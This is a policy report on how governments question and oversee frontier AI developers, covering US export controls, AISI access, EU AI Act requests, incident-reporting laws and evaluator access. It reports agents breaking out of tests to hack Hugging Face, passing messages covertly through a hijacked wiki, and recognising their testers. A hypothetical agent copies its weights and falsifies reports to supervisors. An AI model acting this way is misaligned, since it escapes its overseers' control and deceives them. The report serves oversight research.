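On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. In a House of Lords exchange on 16 June, a peer said the company had received less than 90 minutes' notice. The minister had earlier told the House that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before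 release. Read literally, the directive also barred AISI's British scientists from using them.

Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private. On 26 June, a defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them. This chronology comes from a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) and signed by five Democrats who criticized the process.

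The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards in limited circumstances. The department could reasonably defend acting first and explaining later. If a model can help attack computer networks, publishing details of the jailbreak would help attackers, and waiting for a hearing would leave the model available in the meantime. The senators accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns". But urgency explains only the first few days of silence. Once Anthropic had fixed the flaw or the department had judged it tolerable, the department could have said which had happened.

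On 3 August Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent that letter to six senior officials. They argued that even a justified intervention can do harm if the standards behind it are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Warner's office, called the administration's responses "haphazard". The senators gave the officials 30 days to address nine points in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

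The senators' most useful request was for the criteria that separate an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability and from a capability too dangerous to release. Each needs a different response, such as a patch, a delay or a ban. The senators also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company to change a model, including informally or under threat of export controls, and how officials recorded these instructions. Without a record, nobody can tell later whether a change described as voluntary really was. They also asked how a company could present technical evidence and appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

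Much of the letter is about losing customers to China. The senators noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension, but this does not show that the suspension caused the rise. Their other example is more convincing. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. Safeguards that block investigators along with intruders also do harm, and a testing institute could measure that harm.

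A new dispute began in September over who should test first. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a senior official as saying that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The administration also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This order is understandable for a country that fears attacks on its own networks, but it becomes a problem for an ally if the American review has no deadline or if the company releases the model before the ally can test it.

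A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. De Zoete had already told a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was available only to some American organisations. But he said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all access.

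The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so his statement does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

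### What a good result leaves open

A model may behave well in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that it placed in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that recognises who is testing it will not necessarily change its behaviour, but it could, so a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. Testers can partly guard against this problem by retraining a model to try its hardest or by comparing the test with logs of ordinary use, but both methods require access that customers do not get.

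Short testing periods make rare failures easy to miss. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs. The probability of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.2% for 122 runs. Testers would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. If customers ran the agent a million times a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. More computing power allows more runs, but people still have to design the tasks and work out what the agents did, which is hard to do in the last week before a launch.

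Testing before release can also come too late. Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before the public gets them, and that some may never be sold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations, so a government test timed to a product launch would not have prevented the break-in. It would be better to test a new model when staff first give it tools and substantial work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that automated research could make progress too fast for people to measure capabilities and assess risks. The outside evaluators whom companies have promised to embed might see unreleased models earlier.

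All of this depends on the developer's goodwill and, since September, visibly on Washington's too. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. AISI has a reason to soften its criticism of developers, because it needs access to their future models. Its published findings suggest that it has mostly not done so, though outsiders can't know what it left out. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out making it a legal requirement, and MPs have since proposed a regulator that could require it. After access resumed in October, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

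The government could discourage companies from withdrawing their cooperation without waiting for a law. After each major release, AISI could publish whether it had received the model, how many days it had for testing and whether it could switch the safeguards off. The public would then know if a company had stopped cooperating, and a company that had stopped at the White House's request would have a strong incentive to say so.

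## Using legal powers to compel answers

AISI did not have access to Anthropic's newest model in the autumn of 2026 because it had no legal right to demand it. The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can fine a company that answers its questions falsely.

Legal powers also restrict the questioner. A prime minister can ask a chief executive anything, but under Article 91 of the EU AI Act the Commission can request only the information it needs to check whether a company is complying with the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

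Confidentiality rules bind the officials who read the reply, so a company can tell them things it would not tell a legislator who might publish its letter. The company can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Since 1989, those courts have let the Commission compel companies in competition cases to provide facts and documents, but not to admit wrongdoing. A similar limit probably applies here, so asking when engineers noticed a problem is safer than asking whether the company was negligent.

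| Power | What the company must disclose | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, information request | Documents and information that show compliance | AI Office | By the date in the request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, incident report | The facts of a serious incident and possible remedies | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The same |
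| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; critical safety incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | $3 million for a repeat violation |
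| Congressional subpoena | The documents or testimony it names | The committee | By the date in the subpoena | Prosecution for contempt |
| Federal Trade Commission order | Reports and documents on consumer protection or competition | The commission | By the date in the order | A court order, then penalties for defying it |

The fines differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so California's maximum fine, about $1 million, equals roughly twelve minutes of revenue. A fine of three percent of revenue for those nine months would be about $1 billion.

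### The first European requests

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these providers must address, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office can therefore demand a company's own assessment of loss of control.

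The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the news was already out by then. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received safety questions, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

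According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission's safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is a good one because the evaluators know what they recommended and can contradict a misleading answer.

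It is less clear whether the companies had to reply. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that nobody has to answer a simple request about certain AI systems under the office's supervision, though a misleading reply can still bring a fine. For providers of general-purpose models, it says that ignoring a request can lead to a fine. A company could perhaps argue that only a formal decision would oblige it to answer, but it would risk a fine of 3% of its turnover.

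In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) called this an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the form of the letters was not public. The subjects it lists match those of the August requests, so the letters may be those requests or a follow-up to them.

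The office may struggle to check the answers it receives. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, which could help a small staff decide which answers to doubt.

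### Incidents that European law may miss

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without being asked. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) quotes the duty to send the AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. It also sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", including two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

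OpenAI's agents soon did something that did not fit any of these categories well. In the spring of 2026 they took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers found the posts, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed, and even a strict reporting deadline has no effect until somebody notices the incident.

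Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, drawing on Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it was sent. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, says the company had not reported the incident. It also quotes the Commission as confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third case, in which researchers said the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. The company did report the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious of the three, which suggests that it interprets its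 duty to report narrowly.

A company might also argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). It is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a laboratory test into real systems. OpenAI said an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if an escaped model affected the European market.

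In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The same attack by an unreleased model alone would be harder to bring under the Act, although it might be more worrying.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report "critical safety incidents" and summarize for the state how they assess the risk from models they use in-house. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which also compares Western rules. Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same way as the other two laws, so a loophole in the definition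 would work in all three states.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) show how narrow the definition is in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, so loss of control alone does not count if nobody is hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

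The Hugging Face break-in may not meet this test. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply. A material increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR described the agents' unauthorised message board. The message board makes deception easier to argue but adds less evidence of catastrophic risk.

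They object that a company must answer these difficult questions to know whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to help answer them. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is unexpected or reveals a safety failure, and let agencies revise the criteria as they learn more. A broader duty would produce more trivial reports, but each would take the company little work because existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

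### Congress, the FTC and a duty that lapsed

Congressional committees can ask about almost anything on which Congress might legislate, including matters outside the state definitions. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management opened an investigation into OpenAI. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes his letter to Sam Altman. Hawley alleged that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unauthorised message boards, and that on 26 June the agents found a way to gain administrator access to a software server. He also alleged that between 4 and 7 July the company's leaders rebuilt the server and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

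If Hawley is right, the most important evidence is in internal messages from those four days in July. His letter was only a request for them, but a subpoena could compel OpenAI to hand them over. If a company defies a Senate subpoena, the Senate can ask a court to enforce it or refer the case for prosecution. Both take time, and a committee has to be willing to start the process.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to file a report even when it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report on investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so it may be some time before the public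 learns what the commission asked. The FTC can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety, so it could ask a developer for the internal evidence behind its public promises.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the proposed rule never took effect. A reporting duty that rests on an executive order is easier to end than California's, which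 would take a new state law or action by Congress or the courts to remove.

### How Chinese authorities get their information

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Chinese authorities also get much of their information before a product is released, because public-facing models must be registered and assessed. Zhang and colleagues describe a national standard, issued in April 2025, that sets out how to test for 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it specifies what companies should show in the compulsory assessment.

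Emergency planning gives officials another reason to question developers. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor. Guidance updated that September sorts AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Chinese authorities also do some checking themselves. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute reported tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and judged two of them high-risk. In early 2026, as the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments, the national cybersecurity response centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data.

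Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of these rules address illegal content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. A Chinese regulator may therefore know a lot about how a model answers political questions but much less about whether it could escape human control. The registration rule applies to public-facing services, leaving a gap for in-house models much like the one in Europe. Zhang and colleagues want developers to be required to test for catastrophic risks and adopt safety frameworks.

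Chinese developers publish little about these risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found in a survey that only three of 13 developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the results. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks but had not done so, and neither had several signatories outside China. The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory has been more open, publishing a framework with Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, including loss of control.

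### A loss-of-control incident, step by step

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, staff at a large developer discover that an agent has copied its own weights to servers outside the company. The agent runs on a model already on sale in Europe. For three days it falsified the reports its human supervisors relied on. It also broke into a Belgian delivery firm's computers to get the computing power it needed, but nobody was hurt.

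| Authority | Deadline | Contents of the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay, and by 6 March under the Code of Practice | The model involved, the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, with updates while the incident remains open |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved in-house use |
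| The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Nine o'clock on 4 March | Much the same as in California |

The dates assume the company immediately accepts that each rule applies. The European report is the most demanding. The Commission has published a template for it, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told companies to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. The state reports could be only a few lines long.

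Small changes to the facts would change these duties. If the agent had disabled a power grid, the company would have two days to tell the AI Office. If the agent had put lives in imminent danger, California's law would require the company to alert the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the agent had not deceived anyone, the company would probably not have to file an incident report with California or New York. And if the model had never been on sale in Europe, the company's lawyers could cite the research exemption.

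If the agent had instead been caught before it left the company's network, no authority would have had a clear right to a report, although the incident would have revealed almost as much about the danger.

An official who receives one of the short state reports will need to ask for more. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking how hard the containment was to escape, what pressures the task put on the model, and how long the company took to detect and then stop the behaviour. They would also ask whether staff had seen anything similar before and when the company plans to use the model again. An official with no power to investigate must rely on the company to answer.

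### Does compulsion make companies less candid?

So far, there is only weak evidence that compulsion discourages candour, though executives may speak more freely when a mistake cannot lead to a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The reporting duty already existed, though the Commission could not yet enforce it. Australia had no comparable rule, and OpenAI took 84 days to report the Medicare breach by email. The incidents were too different for a firm comparison, but the legal duty does not seem to have discouraged the companies from reporting.

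Reporting duties may cause more problems by being unclear than by being compulsory. If a company reports a borderline case, it may seem to accept that the law covers such cases, so its lawyers have a reason to advise against reporting. The Commission has tried to reassure companies by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may also assess less if they have to report only what their risk assessments find. They propose a minimum standard for the assessments.

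There is almost no evidence yet of how companies behave once regulators start imposing penalties. As of mid-October 2026, the AI Office had not found a breach by OpenAI or Anthropic or sanctioned either company. No fines under California's or Illinois's law are publicly known, and New York cannot enforce its law until January.

The worry about secrets is reasonable when an answer describes how a company guards its model weights, but too much secrecy is also a risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of in-house models, so a warning received by an agency in Illinois might never reach anyone else. The EU Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. A government without its own powers to compel answers, such as Britain's, could seek such an agreement.

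Regulation has kept some products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama model from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable, though that dispute was mainly about personal data. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether information requests will have the same effect. OpenAI has signed the EU's full Code of Practice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told legislators that they support some mandatory rules. Reporting alone should not drive developers away, since a first notice to a regulator can fit on one page.

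## Obtaining voluntary commitments and checking them

Most governments cannot make frontier developers file the reports that the EU can demand, but any government can ask for a voluntary commitment. Officials usually start by asking what a company already does. If an executive says that outsiders test the company's models before release, for example, an official can ask for a written commitment that they always will. Officials can later ask whether the company kept its word, which takes less expertise than judging whether its models are safe.

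### What makes a promise checkable

Here are two promises that might follow from a question about agents escaping from tests:

> We will share information about serious incidents with governments.

> From 1 January 2027 we will publish, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the number of times one of our agents acted outside its permitted environment. An outside evaluator will compare that number with our logs and publish what it finds.

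A company could keep the shorter promise with a single phone call. The longer one names an act and a date, so everyone can tell when the company is late. Publication lets legislators and reporters see the result. The evaluator can catch undercounted incidents; otherwise, the company with the weakest monitoring would report the fewest and look the safest.

Companies can have innocent reasons to prefer vague commitments. A precise promise may be out of date within a year, and an American company that breaks a public promise risks a claim that it misled its customers. Since the company's draft will probably be looser, an official who wants precision should bring their own to the meeting.

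### The three main sets

Seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists them. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming), covering biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

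These commitments originally applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have had to do anything. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

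At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says how it will test for it. The company then sets a threshold and lists the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

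The White House accord of 29 September 2026 fits on one page. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies had signed the two earlier sets. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

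- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses them from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

| | Named act | Date | Published result | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
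| White House, 2023 | Clear for some promises, such as rewards for reporting flaws, but vague for others, such as protecting children | None | Required for one commitment of the eight | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | February 2025 for the framework | The framework itself | None required |
| White House accord, 2026 | Set up four layers of control | None | None | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |

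The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for it on the company's website. It is much harder to find out whether the company follows it. The accord is the only set of commitments that requires an outside check, but the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the government or the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet and agree on standards among themselves.

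One clause of the accord gives outsiders something to check. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes text in which each company promises to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Victims sometimes notice a break-in without the developer's help, and each break-in they report is evidence that a company's controls failed.

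### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used evidence available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

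The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven already worked in ways that fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies had partly promised to do what they were already doing.

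Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight areas, whether one uses the 17% in the paper's abstract or the 23% in its results. The two figures differ only because the software company Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Companies have good reason to keep details of their defences from thieves, but for each of the three indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more.

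Anthropic's result shows how the scoring works:

| Commitment | Indicators | Points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | Tests by its own staff and by outside experts |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | Member of an industry forum; gave the US institute early access to models |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 2 | Did not say that only staff who need the weights can reach them |
| Reporting by outsiders | 2 | 2 | Paid people to find flaws |
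| Marking AI content | 4 | 4 | Made no audio or image models, so received all four by default |
| Public reporting | 7 | 7 | Published capabilities, limits and test results |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 2 | No evidence of empowered safety teams or work on privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0 | No qualifying projects |
| Total | 30 | 24 | |

Anthropic scored 24 points out of 30, or 80%, the second-highest score. Without the four default points, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. The scores also depend on the weighting. Public reporting counts for seven points and weight security for only three, although weight security seems more important for catastrophic risk. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Anthropic's score is again 77% and OpenAI's rises to 85%, so OpenAI's lead of one indicator becomes a lead of eight percentage points.

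Some individual points are debatable too. To earn the third point for red-teaming, a company had to cover every danger listed in the commitment. Amazon did not get it, partly because the researchers found no evidence that it tested for self-replication. They gave Anthropic the point without mentioning self-replication in their stated reason, though they did mention it in their evidence for another indicator. Anthropic also earned a child-protection point for reporting child abuse material to a national clearing house, which US law already requires of online services that find it.

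Scores based on public documents measure publicity as well as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company may have scored zero for work it did but did not announce, or earned a point only by describing its work well. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

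The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, saying what they have done about each commitment. A government could make this a condition of taking part in the signing ceremony, when companies most want its approval. It could also ask companies directly what they have done. When *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories a year after they signed, six replied.

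### Which companies published frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. By one count, eight of the twenty had not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but covers only nine companies, some of them not signatories. On 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline set for the Paris summit, Mistral and Z.ai (which had signed as Zhipu) still had no framework. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

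DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they had not promised one at Seoul. They were among 17 Chinese companies that signed separate commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that these companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five new companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Counting only Seoul frameworks therefore misses some Chinese promises, although one of the index's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic".

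The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent nine companies a 35-question survey, which five completed. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems.

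Outsiders cannot recalculate these grades as they can the White House scores, because each expert chose how to weight the indicators and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on the subject. Companies score better on one indicator for completing its survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

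An official preparing questions will get more from the facts in the index than from the grades. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The other eight companies did not disclose how their external testing related to internal use, so an official could ask each of them for the dates when staff began using a model and when external testers finished testing it.

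### Letting evaluators inside

Public documents cannot settle whether a company follows its own rules. Dario Amodei proposed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators in September 2026 and Sam Altman promised to match it, giving officials two pledges that might fill this gap. Tests before release come too late for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. The point is sound, although Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in making it because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

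Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with this kind of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what sort of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

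Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A headline about "independent evaluators" could refer to either arrangement.

Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank inspectors also work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation.

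OpenAI's agreements of 16 November involve more organisations but less access. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could work covertly against their developers. It will publish two reports. It may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey and wanted to study internal incidents.
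- Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models used only in-house.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company.

These are real investigations by capable groups, and OpenAI calls them a first phase. Apollo's terms are fairly strong, since OpenAI cannot demand that a finding be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. But the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the main thing a government would want to know. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the scheme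 a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance, but they also had direct experience from working closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its promise under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the accord plausible, and the accord's wording supports him, because signatories promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator without saying for how long, with what access or whether anyone outside the company would see the results. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made the same promise and could meet it with a much smaller arrangement than METR's team at Anthropic.

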